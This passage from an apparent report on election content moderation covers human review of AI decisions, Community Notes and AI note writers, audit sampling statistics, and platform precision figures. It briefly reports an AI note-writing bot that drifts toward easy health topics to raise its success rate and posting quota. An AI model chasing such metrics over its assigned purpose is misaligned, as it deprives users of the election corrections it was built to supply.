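Two studies closer to moderation are more encouraging. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Using the AI's rating when it was confident and a person's rating when it was not worked better than relying on either throughout. People given an AI assistant relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. This suggests that the reviewer's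 screen in Alder County should show the county's notice, if the software can find it, and leave out the 0.97 score.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues had people write rules for when to trust a moderation model, rather than check its decisions one by one. The approach showed promise in improving the model's results, and it scales much better than individual review. An election team could use it to stop the model from acting alone on posts that mention when polls close.

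None of these experiments tested professional moderators on election posts, so the size of the effect on a real platform is unknown.

### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He argues that the policies share two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight they are assigned. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they let agencies adopt faulty or controversial software with a false sense of security, and they shift the blame for its errors to the front-line employee who was supposed to catch them.

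Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He does not propose removing people from decisions. Much of this applies to platforms. Brazil's court could require human review of ad restrictions, but it couldn't establish afterwards whether the review had taken place or corrected anything. Public approval is harder to apply to platforms because private companies are not subject to such a process.

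There is evidence that human reviewers can catch some of an automated system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied US child-welfare workers whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. However, they also had other information about each family, and a moderator with only a minute, a score and a screenshot has much less to go on.

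Later researchers mostly accept Green's evidence and ask what would make oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that institutions should assume overseers may fail and build in checks on them.

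Both sides would reject a reviewer who can't look anything up and has a quota to meet, so they disagree only about who must prove that review works. Green's answer seems right for elections, because a company can test its own reviewers cheaply by adding posts whose correct decisions are already known to the queue and counting how many of the software's mistakes the reviewers reverse.

### A second model as reviewer

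A company without enough human reviewers can have a second model check the first model's decisions. If each model is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. If the second model repeats 60% of the first model's errors, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, of cases, which is twelve times as many.

The gain also depends on what happens when the models disagree. If the second model simply has the last word, the final error rate is its own 5%, and the check has achieved nothing. Suppose instead that a person settles every disagreement correctly. For 100,000 cases, the arithmetic is:

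| | Independent errors | Second model repeats 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree and a person decides | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| Both models are wrong and nobody notices | 250 | 3,000 |

Models that make the same errors disagree less often, so they create less work for reviewers and look more reliable on a dashboard. A company that chose a pair of models for its low disagreement rate would pick the worse pair.

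Removing a post only when both models flag it doesn't avoid the problem. If the models' errors are independent, this rule cuts wrongful removals to 0.25% of harmless posts, but it misses 9.75% of violations, almost twice as many as one model would.

Models tend to make the same mistakes when they share training or information, and a platform can at least change the information. X's AI note writer includes a checker that compares images in a post with full-page captures of the sources cited in the draft. If the draft says that a picture is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same picture. A checker with this evidence can catch mistakes that a second reading of the same text would miss. In Alder County, a second model with access to the county's website would be more useful than a better model without it.

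According to Miller and colleagues, X's writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest feed, and its automated checks let through notes on 8,981. X eventually displayed notes on 946 of those posts, or 10.5%. Many notes never receive enough ratings for a decision, so the checks were not necessarily wrong about the rest.

### Extra review for candidates and parties

Under Meta's cross-check program, when software or a reviewer finds a violation in a selected account's post, the post can stay up until more reviewers have looked at it.

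The case for including candidates in prior human review is strong. A wrongful suspension keeps a campaign's messages from thousands of followers, and opponents have a motive to file false reports. When the Oversight Board examined cross-check in a December 2022 opinion, Meta was making around 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. Reviewing candidates' flags is also feasible. If 30,000 candidates each drew one flag a week and each flag took ten minutes, about 167 reviewers working 30 hours a week could check them all.

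But candidates can do more harm than most users when they break a rule, because more people see and believe what they post. The Board found that decisions on cross-checked posts took more than five days on average, and 12 days in the United States. At the US pace, a candidate's false voting date posted a week before an election could stay up until after the vote. The Board also concluded that the programme mainly served Meta's business interests, and that Meta didn't track whether the extra review produced more accurate decisions.

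The lists can also leave out little-known candidates. Meta accepted most of the Board's recommendations in full or in part, but it declined to mark publicly which accounts were on the lists, so rival candidates can't check whether they have the same protection.

Much of the objection to human review before an intervention is that posts stay up in the meantime, but a platform can require the review without leaving every post up. It could take its list of accounts that get this review from the electoral authority's register of candidates, promise each candidate a specialist reviewer within an hour or two, and still hold back posts that give false voting dates until the reviewer decides. Election offices belong on the list too, since their posts about voting can also look like violations.

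### How Community Notes gets people to approve what software writes

Community Notes reverses the usual order of review by leaving the post up and holding the correction until volunteers approve it. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that draft notes. Volunteers rate each draft as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

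To measure this agreement, X scores the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits a formula to all the ratings that volunteers have ever given:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, and X infers both only from past ratings. When the two have the same sign, the predicted rating is higher. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In its public guide, X has set the basic threshold for display at 0.40, with some further conditions.

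Suppose μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone, and each rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. Note A gets an average rating of 0.9 from the first group and 0.1 from the second. Solving the two equations gives i_n = 0.20, so X doesn't display it. Note B gets 0.8 and 0.7, which gives i_n = 0.45, so X displays it. If nine in ten raters belong to the first group, A has a higher overall average than B, 0.82 against 0.79, but X still doesn't display A.

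The real calculation also penalises large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the formula attributes a pattern to politics wherever possible. The penalty also pulls i_n towards zero for notes with few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

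This form of human approval is demanding, and it avoids relying on a single reviewer who may be tired. But the formula measures only agreement, so a note that correctly describes vote counting stays hidden if one side won't accept it.

### What the evidence says about AI note writers

AI programs quickly came to write most visible notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI writer alone wrote 52%.

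Studies disagree on whether volunteers approve AI notes more often than human ones. In the seven months to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. For political notes, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. But AI writers can draft notes only for posts in X's feeds, mostly ones users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared their own AI writer with people on the same posts and found that X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

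Timing explains at least part of this. When a post had both human and AI notes, a human note came first about two-thirds of the time, and human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. When Li and Bakker counted only volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). Raters on the left, right and centre all rated AI notes more favourably, though the difference was smallest on the right. AI drafts therefore seem at least as acceptable to raters as human ones when the same people rate both, but neither study shows that they are more accurate.

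Volunteer raters do stop some bad drafts, but a draft can still spread because many volunteers see it before it is approved. In autumn 2025, an AI writer drafted a note claiming that a new video of a No Kings protest in Boston was from 2017. The raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread and became the basis of a post by Senator Ted Cruz, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

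Raters who marked AI notes as unhelpful most often complained that the post didn't need a note. R Street Institute gives the example of a note on a joke post that correctly identified where a meme character came from. It estimates that volunteers spent about 43,100 hours rating AI notes in those seven months, assuming 1.5 minutes per rating. Each AI note that reached the public took 304 ratings, or 7.6 hours of volunteers' time, compared with 908 ratings, or almost 23 hours, for each human note.

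To save that time, X's writer deletes drafts when early ratings suggest that they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. People still decide which notes appear, but they increasingly choose from drafts that software has selected. The writer also learns from past ratings, so it gets better at producing notes that raters like and becomes less likely to write unpopular ones.

X's quotas also give AI writers a reason to choose subjects on which notes succeed. An AI writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. The newsletter Agents of Influence describes a bot built to check claims about the 2026 US midterms. Its builder personally approves each draft before volunteers see it. The bot has started writing about health to raise its output, and its notes on subjects such as body odour do well. Its note on a false story that James Talarico,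 the Texas Senate candidate, had been in a mental institution received five ratings. People and bots had proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about him, and about 2% had succeeded when the builder checked.

### Why election notes rarely appear

Corrections about elections had struggled before AI writers arrived. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes. X displayed about 12% of those that called a post misleading, and 85% never reached a verdict. Notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same weeks in all four countries studied:

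| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the formula produces this gap because it withholds notes on subjects that divide people, though weaker notes about elections may explain some of it. Notes can also arrive too late. In early 2025, half of the successful notes appeared more than 15 hours after the original post, so a false poll closing time posted on the eve of a vote would often mislead voters before a note appeared.

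Approval isn't final, either. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared, more often when they were on political posts. Once a note becomes visible, people who disagree with its author tend to rate it down, sometimes in an organised way. CJR describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate one note as unhelpful. The note lost its approved status about a day later.

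Meta uses a similar agreement rule in its version of Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes* says that a contributor's ratings count only after the contributor has submitted ten. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company still removes misinformation that is likely to interfere directly with political processes. The Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce notes before or during major elections where its safeguards can't contain serious risks to political institutions.

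### NewsGuard's sample of midterm posts

In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested X's system on false claims about the US midterms. It reviewed 189 posts that matched its database of debunked claims. A day later, 176 of them, or 93.1%, had no visible note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One of the 176 presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud, although a judge had ordered the extension because a new rule had confused voters about where to vote. The post had been up for seven months and had more than 270,000 views.

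The result is good evidence that well-known falsehoods were circulating uncorrected two weeks before the election, but it doesn't establish that X misses 93% of false election posts. NewsGuard selected posts that matched claims it already knew about, so the sample is weak evidence about new or local rumours. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes NewsGuard as saying that X failed to flag 93.1% of false claims, but the figure is a percentage of posts. NewsGuard was tracking only 27 midterm claims, and a single widely repeated claim could account for a large share of those posts.

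The sample may also leave out some of the system's successes, because it couldn't include posts that people deleted before NewsGuard did its review on 19 October. Miller and colleagues cite research in which a displayed note roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete a misleading post. The count also excludes harmless posts that carried a mistaken note, so it doesn't measure precision.

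A post may lack a note because nobody drafted one, too few volunteers rated the draft, or the raters disagreed. More AI writers would help only with the first problem. X publishes its notes and ratings, so researchers could check how often each problem occurred among the 176 posts.

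## Measuring errors that nobody reports

Because NewsGuard did not draw its posts at random, its result can't give an error rate for X as a whole. To estimate one, auditors need a random sample of decisions, and complaints are a poor substitute. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, found that Facebook had reversed only 1.16% of its takedowns of supposedly undeclared political ads in 2020 and early 2021. They then re-judged a random sample of US takedowns and found that 55% were wrong, almost 50 times the reversal rate.

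### How an audit sample works

An audit of precision starts with a full list of the decisions to be checked, such as every post a platform removed in September for giving false voting information. The list has to include removals the platform later reversed, because dropping them would hide known mistakes. A computer then draws posts from the list at random, giving each the same chance.

Reviewers judge each post without seeing the software's score or what happened to it. As in a review queue, auditors should mix in some posts the platform left up, and exclude these when they calculate precision. Reviewers also need time to look up the facts as they stood when the post appeared.

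A second reviewer judges the same posts independently, and a third settles any disagreement. Auditors should still publish how often the first two disagreed, because frequent disagreement suggests that the rule is unclear.

The share of sampled removals that were correct is the estimate of precision. Its margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the precision and n the number of decisions in the sample. To find the sample needed for a given margin e, rearrange this to

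n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

To estimate a precision near 90% with a margin of 2 points, auditors need to check about 865 removal decisions (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004). If reviewers found 779 of the 865 removals correct, the auditors could report a precision of 90%, with a range of roughly 88% to 92%. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many decisions, about 3,460.

The number of removals hardly affects the sample size auditors need, unless that number is small. A sample of 865 works as well for a billion removals as for a million. For 500 removals in a small country, auditors would need to check about 317.

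The margin of error covers only the chance variation in which posts are sampled. If true precision is 90% but reviewers misjudge 5% of posts in each direction, the audit's estimate will average 86%, and a bigger sample will narrow the margin without correcting the estimate. This is a reason to pay for second judgements before paying for more posts.

### Why one sample is not enough

Suppose 95% of a platform's removals are of English posts, with a precision of 91%, and 5% are of Spanish posts, with a precision of 70%. Overall precision is about 90%, which doesn't reveal the higher error rate in Spanish. A sample of 865 removals would contain about 43 Spanish posts, too few to estimate their precision to within 13 points either way. Auditors need a separate Spanish sample to find the problem reliably.

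The same goes for regions and types of action. Portuguese posts in Brazil and in Portugal concern different candidates and voting rules, and a system that is good at removing posts may be bad at suspending accounts. Sampling four types of action in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 96 samples, or about 83,000 decisions. With two five-minute judgements per decision, 23 people would need about 100 six-hour days. A company could reduce the work by auditing first where an election is due and accepting a 5-point margin of error elsewhere, which takes 139 decisions per sample.

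Platforms probably need some pressure to do this for smaller languages. Denmark's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati reviewed the transparency reports of the eight largest social media platforms and found that the platforms gave unequal priority to the EU's languages (*Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation*, 2026).

Meta measures precision separately for each kind of violation. *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement, so it would be wrong to apply the precision of one to the other. Meta uses each category's precision and number of removals to estimate its mistakes, then adds them up. Where it has too few samples for a category, it uses the precision of the next broader one. It probably does this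 for voting rules, which produce relatively few removals, and the broader figure would hide any weakness specific to them.

### Finding violations that the system left up

Missed violations take much more work to measure because they are so rare among the posts a platform leaves alone. At a rate of 0.1%, reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged posts will find about ten. Chance has a large effect on a count that small, so the true rate might be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Reviewers would have to read about 384,000 posts to estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, which would take 6,400 hours at a minute per post.

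Auditors can do better by using the classifier's scores. Most missed violations will have scored fairly high without reaching the threshold, so reviewers read far more of the high-scoring posts than a random draw would give them. They then weight each result by the number of posts it represents. Here is an invented platform with 10 million posts left up:

| | Score of 0.30 or more | Score below 0.30 |
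|---|---|---|
| Posts left up | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Posts reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations found | 400 | 1 |
| Posts that each reviewed post represents | 20 | 1,980 |
| Estimated violations | 8,000 | 1,980 |

The weighted estimate is 9,980 violations, or 0.1% of posts. Ignoring the weights would put the rate at 4%, because 401 of the 10,000 sampled posts were violations. The margin of error is about a third smaller than for a simple random sample of the same size. Staff also have 401 missed violations to learn from, instead of the ten or so that such a sample would probably have found.

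Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. The total would have been 8,000 if reviewers had found no violations there and 11,960 if they had found two. Skipping this group would miss violations that the classifier doesn't recognise, because it gives them low scores. Auditors could also heavily sample a separate group of posts that mention polling hours, whatever their scores.

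A sample with no violations doesn't prove that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n random posts is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Finding no violations in 5,000 low-scoring posts would still allow a rate of up to 0.06%, or 5,940 violations among 9.9 million posts. Likewise, an auditor who finds no mistakes in 300 removals can claim only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

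Company statistics can easily be mistaken for recall. In May 2026, Meta (2026) told the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for bullying and harassment. Among other data, it reported that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta acted on, so it would be the same if Meta and its users had missed another billion.

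Outsiders have tried to estimate the prevalence of misinformation. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) measured it on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and its results were consistent with those from an earlier period. Prevalence alone doesn't give recall either, because it also depends on how much bad content people post. The L.A. Times' *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which violent threats and wishes of harm in replies to ten US candidates on X rose fivefold before the midterms. Like the earlier counts of abuse on Facebook, this count doesn't show that enforcement weakened.

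### Watching for sudden jumps

An audit takes days or weeks, but a faulty bank entry can do its damage in an afternoon. Live monitoring is quicker because software counts removals and reversals every hour for each detector, language and bank entry, and alerts staff when a count is far above normal. If a detector usually removes 100 posts an hour and the removals are independent, random variation will mostly leave the count between 80 and 120, so a count of 170 deserves attention.

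Staff have to choose how large a jump triggers an alert. Checking 2,000 detectors every hour means 48,000 checks a day. An alert at three standard deviations above normal (130 removals in this example) would produce about 65 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. An alert at five standard deviations would produce almost none, but it would miss smaller faults. Posts also arrive in bursts as voting approaches, so comparing removals with the number of posts on the same subject helps staff tell a busy evening from a broken detector.

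Some serious faults barely change the number of removals. If 1,000 removals an hour normally include 100 mistakes, doubling the mistakes raises the total only to 1,100, which looks like ordinary variation on a platform with uneven traffic. But precision falls from 90% to 82%. If reviewers re-judged 100 random removals every hour, they would find about 18 wrong instead of 10, and two or three such hours in a row would be good evidence of a fault. Reversals would also show the problem, but later. A small hourly audit like this could have caught the bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025.

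A jump in takedowns can also mean that enforcement has started working. Carolan (2026) reports in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* that Meta issued 687 takedown notices for political ads in Cyprus in 2026 in the 30 hours after researchers met the company to discuss the ads. The previous record for a single day was about four. Staff who saw only the count would have good reason to suspect a malfunction, so someone has to look at a few of the ads before switching anything off.

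The employee on duty also needs the authority to stop one detector in one language from removing posts, without first asking the team that built it. Otherwise a fault discovered on a Sunday night may have to wait for a meeting on Monday. The company also has to keep the list of people on duty up to date. A Meta employee described trying to report problems to teams that no longer existed.

When automatic removal is stopped, the detector can still score posts and send the highest-scoring ones to reviewers, or apply a short holding measure. This matters a great deal for a detector that looks for false voting dates, because real violations spread every hour without enforcement. Restarting automatic removal should require a second person's approval and a fresh sample, and the company should record who stopped it, when and why.

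Meta's circuit breaker for its banks does part of this automatically after a small number of successful appeals. If complaints alone were enough, a group spreading a false voting date could stop enforcement by complaining repeatedly.

### What Meta's precision figures cover

Meta began publishing its precision in December 2025. It uses the standard definition, and its published figures are averages for the whole world:

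| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | Around 91% | Around 92% |

The later figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which announced the first ones, also said the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both numbers can be true because one divides the mistakes by all removals and the other divides them by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which nobody would think of removing. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, Meta counted about 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. If those totals cover the quarter, they come to more than half a million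 a day.

The method resembles the audit described above. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label samples of content that the company has acted on, in multiple languages, and the result comes with a 95% range. Meta "may" have two people review a sample, with a third to break ties. The description doesn't mention hiding the original decision from them. (Its worked example is also garbled. It describes 9,800 to 9,900 items in every 10,000 as "incorrectly identified" when it means correctly.)

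Publishing precision is an improvement on Meta's earlier claims that it had cut mistakes by half or more, because readers can see what total the percentage is based on. But like Meta's averages for its language models, these figures can hide a high error rate on election posts. If Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision, adding one million removals of posts about voting, half of them wrong, would lower overall precision only to 91.9%.

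Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* page reports precision and false positives as totals across its policies. Since Meta needs separate precision figures to calculate its false positives, it must already have some of the breakdown that outsiders want. Where its samples are large enough, Meta could publish these figures by policy, language and country, along with the sample sizes, with little new measurement.

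The measure's definition creates other limits. It covers "the majority" of Meta's enforcement actions on content, but there is no public list of what it leaves out. It concerns pieces of content, so it presumably excludes the suspension of the No Kings account. It also excludes missed violations, so a company can raise its precision by acting only on the easiest cases. Instagram's rise from above 87% to around 92% could reflect better decisions, a different mix of removals, or both.

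Meta's own staff or contractors also decide what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) covered how the company prepared and calculated its enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021, well before it published precision figures. A similar report now could confirm that Meta followed its own method, but outsiders would have to judge the sampled posts themselves to find out whether Meta's labels are right.

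### Facebook's political ad decisions in 2020 and 2021

Ads are easier for outsiders to audit than posts because Meta keeps a public library of them, but Le Pochat and colleagues still had to build their own archive. Facebook's data feed for researchers included only ads already known to be political, so it left out the political ads Facebook had missed. About once a day from July 2020 to February 2021, the team collected the active ads of every page it was tracking, then checked each ad again after 14 days. The archive held 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad.

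Facebook required advertisers to declare political ads, and the audit measured how well it caught the ones they had not declared. Facebook labelled 72,678 of these ads as political and took them down within two weeks of their first appearance.

To estimate precision, three of the researchers judged 300 of the US takedowns using Facebook's own definition of a political ad. They agreed that 55% of the ads (±5.6 points) were not political and that 22% were. They could not agree on the remaining 23%, mostly ads about social issues where it was unclear whether the advertiser was trying to influence opinion. The study counted all the disputed ads as correct takedowns in its headline precision of 45%, so the true value could be as low as 22%. Many of the mistakes were plain commercial ads. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's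 ad inviting people to look at new cars.

The researchers could identify missed violations without judging each ad, because Facebook's rules required candidates and parties to declare every ad. Any undeclared ad on their pages was a violation, whatever it contained. The researchers found 116,963 violations that Facebook had missed, which means it caught 22% of all violations (its recall). Facebook was wrong about 83% of the undeclared ads that either it or the researchers considered political.

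The 22% excludes the roughly four million ads that advertisers had declared properly, and those that Facebook rejected before they ran. Facebook claimed to have rejected about 3.3 million US submissions ahead of the election because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. The 22% therefore measures how well Facebook caught undeclared ads that got past that first check. The worldwide precision figure is based on the assumption that the US error rate applied everywhere.

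The choice of denominator also changes the miss rate for individual countries. Facebook missed only 0.96% of all ads from clearly political US pages, mainly because those pages had declared nearly all of them. Of the 11,356 ads they did not declare, Facebook caught 416, or 3.7%. In Malaysia, it missed up to 45% of all ads from clearly political pages.

Meta has replaced much of the technology since the audit, so the results can't show how its current systems perform. The audit is still the fullest outside measurement of both kinds of error on election material, and its method would work again wherever an ad library shows every active ad.

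### Test ads in 2022

Researchers can also submit ads that clearly break a rule and count how many the platform accepts. Because they know that every ad should be rejected, they don't need access to the company's records. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S* describes a test of this kind, which the campaign group Global Witness and a New York University team ran shortly before the 2022 US midterms. They submitted the same ten English and ten Spanish ads to three platforms. Half contained false voting information, such as the wrong election date, and half tried to discredit the election. The team deleted the ads before the public could see them.

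TikTok approved 18 of the 20 false election ads. YouTube rejected them all and banned the channel. Facebook approved three English ads and two Spanish ones. When the team tried again two days later from a different account, Facebook approved two English ads and five Spanish ones. YouTube had approved every false election ad in a similar test in Brazil.

A second test, described in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* from December 2022, used ten real death threats against election workers as ads, each in English and Spanish. Facebook accepted 15 of the 20 ads, while TikTok and YouTube suspended the accounts that submitted them.

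Meta objected both times that the samples were small and unrepresentative, and it was partly right about their size. With ten ads per language, an approval rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 81%, so the tests can't establish that Facebook was worse in Spanish. By the rule of three, even YouTube, which caught all 20 ads, could still miss about 15% of similar ones. But Facebook's 15 approvals out of 20 are enough to show that its system did not reliably catch explicit death threats in ads.

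The second objection matters more for estimating recall. The team chose blatant violations and withdrew the ads before publication, so the test didn't cover any checks that Meta makes after an ad goes live. Such tests are best at revealing a particular gap in enforcement. Repeating them every week with newly written ads would cost very little and would show whether the company had closed the gap. These results, like those of the ad audit, are too old to describe any platform's current performance.

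### Political ads in the EU since the 2025 bans

Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, as new transparency rules took effect. *The Houdini Ads* (2025), by the Hungarian think tank Political Capital, found that most political ads had disappeared, though some still ran on both companies' platforms.

Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) compiles later counts from before Hungary's April 2026 election. Three Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle or local news outlets ran 1,257 ads promoting the justice minister, who was standing for parliament. Meta classified 45 of them, about 4%, as political. Researchers had selected these pages because they seemed to be used to get around the ban, so the 4% does not estimate Meta's recall across Hungary.

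In another group, 20 pages linked to the governing party, Fidesz, ran 456 ads in six weeks. Meta had classified 31% of them as political by 13 February and 71% by 16 February. An auditor who used the first figure would have judged Meta much more harshly than one who waited three days, though many of the ads had already reached voters by then. Audits should therefore record how long each violation stayed up as well as whether the platform eventually acted.

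The Hungarian counts also depend on which language version of Meta's rule applies. The English version covers any ad by or about a candidate. Liberties argues that the Hungarian version can be read as covering only ads meant to influence an election. Under that reading, some of the apparent misses would have been permitted.

The Cyprus audit covered more platforms. Researchers took the official list of 753 candidates for the May 2026 parliamentary election and searched the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for their names and parties. They found at least 2,457 political ads on Meta, which removed fewer than 1% while the ads were running. TikTok, which has banned political ads since 2019, ran 887 and removed one in the first 220 days. They found one offending advertiser on Google, with 15 ads.

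Carolan reports that the researchers attributed Google's low count of violations to its identity checks on advertisers, whereas Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political without checking whether they were candidates. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that Meta could easily check buyers against candidates' names, which are public. But Google's count may also be low partly because of how it keeps records. According to Liberties, Google deletes offending ads from its public library when it terminates them, while Meta keeps them visible. An auditor who searches after a deletion can't count the ad as a violation or as a successful catch.

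None of these audits can measure overall recall, because outsiders don't know how many ads the platforms rejected before publication. The audits also didn't test whether the bans blocked legitimate ads by mistake. They do show that violations were easy to find. The Cyprus project, for example, took two people about a month each.

### When one party loses more posts

Audits can also help settle accusations of political bias. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true even when politically balanced groups of ordinary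 people, or Republicans alone, judged which sites were low quality.

A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have affected one group more. The study shows that we should expect unequal suspension rates whether or not Twitter was neutral, so we can't use those rates to determine whether it was. It doesn't prove that Twitter was neutral, because it could not establish whether each suspension was justified.

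To see what would, take two invented camps that each publish 10,000 posts. Camp A breaks the rules more often, but the system treats both alike, catching 80% of violations and wrongly removing 1% of harmless posts:

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 500 | 100 |
| Violations removed | 400 | 80 |
| Harmless posts removed | 95 | 99 |
| All removals | 495 | 179 |
| Precision | 81% | 45% |

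Both camps can accurately complain about the software, although it has treated them identically. Camp A lost almost three times as many posts as Camp B, while most of Camp B's removals were mistakes. Precision differs between the camps because it depends on how common violations are, so comparing precision alone can mislead. It is fairer to compare what share of each camp's harmless posts the system removes and what share of its violations the system catches. Equal removal totals are not evidence of fairness either, since a biased system could produce them by being lenient towards the camp that breaks more rules.

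To measure those shares, auditors need random samples of both removed and untouched posts from each camp. Reviewers with different politics should judge the posts, with names and party symbols hidden where this doesn't change the meaning. Auditors could start with registered candidates and party accounts, whose affiliation is public, to avoid sorting ordinary users by their politics. Comparing the camps also takes larger samples than estimating a single share. If two separately estimated shares each have a margin of error of 2 percentage points, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.8.

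Researchers can also measure unreported errors with a controlled experiment. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias and colleagues, 2021), six people tried to place 238 ads on Facebook in autumn 2018. The ads were for subjects that a reviewer might mistake for election material, such as Veterans Day events and national parks. The researchers estimated how the chance of publication varied with political leaning. Facebook wrongly prohibited ten of the ads, and Google prohibited none of those it received. With so few errors, the experiment could not reliably have detected a gap between left and right of less than about five percentage points, even if the 238 ads had been split equally between them.

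Pairing the items makes such experiments more sensitive. Testers write one post, make a second version with the rival candidate's name, and submit both from similar accounts. Only pairs that the platform treats differently carry information about bias. If 500 pairs produced 20 in which only camp A's version came down and eight in which only camp B's did, a neutral system would produce a split at least that uneven less than 4% of the time. That result would justify a closer look at the detector, but not a conclusion about anyone's motives.

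The two versions also have to be equally natural. In tests of Meta AI in Brazil, replacing "Flávio" with "Lula" exposed a difference in how the name filter treated the two candidates, but the filter would have looked even-handed if the replacement had been "Luiz".

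## Reports, appeals and restoring accounts before the vote

An audit can show a company that it misses many violations, but users still have to file a report to get a particular post taken down, or an appeal to get an account back. Software can close either one before anyone reads it.

### Following a report

Suppose that on the Monday before a Tuesday election, someone posts that Alder County is voting on Wednesday this year. A resident reports the post as false information.

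If one of Meta's language models clears a reported post with high confidence, the report ends before a person sees it. Otherwise the post waits for a reviewer, and the polls may close before one opens it.

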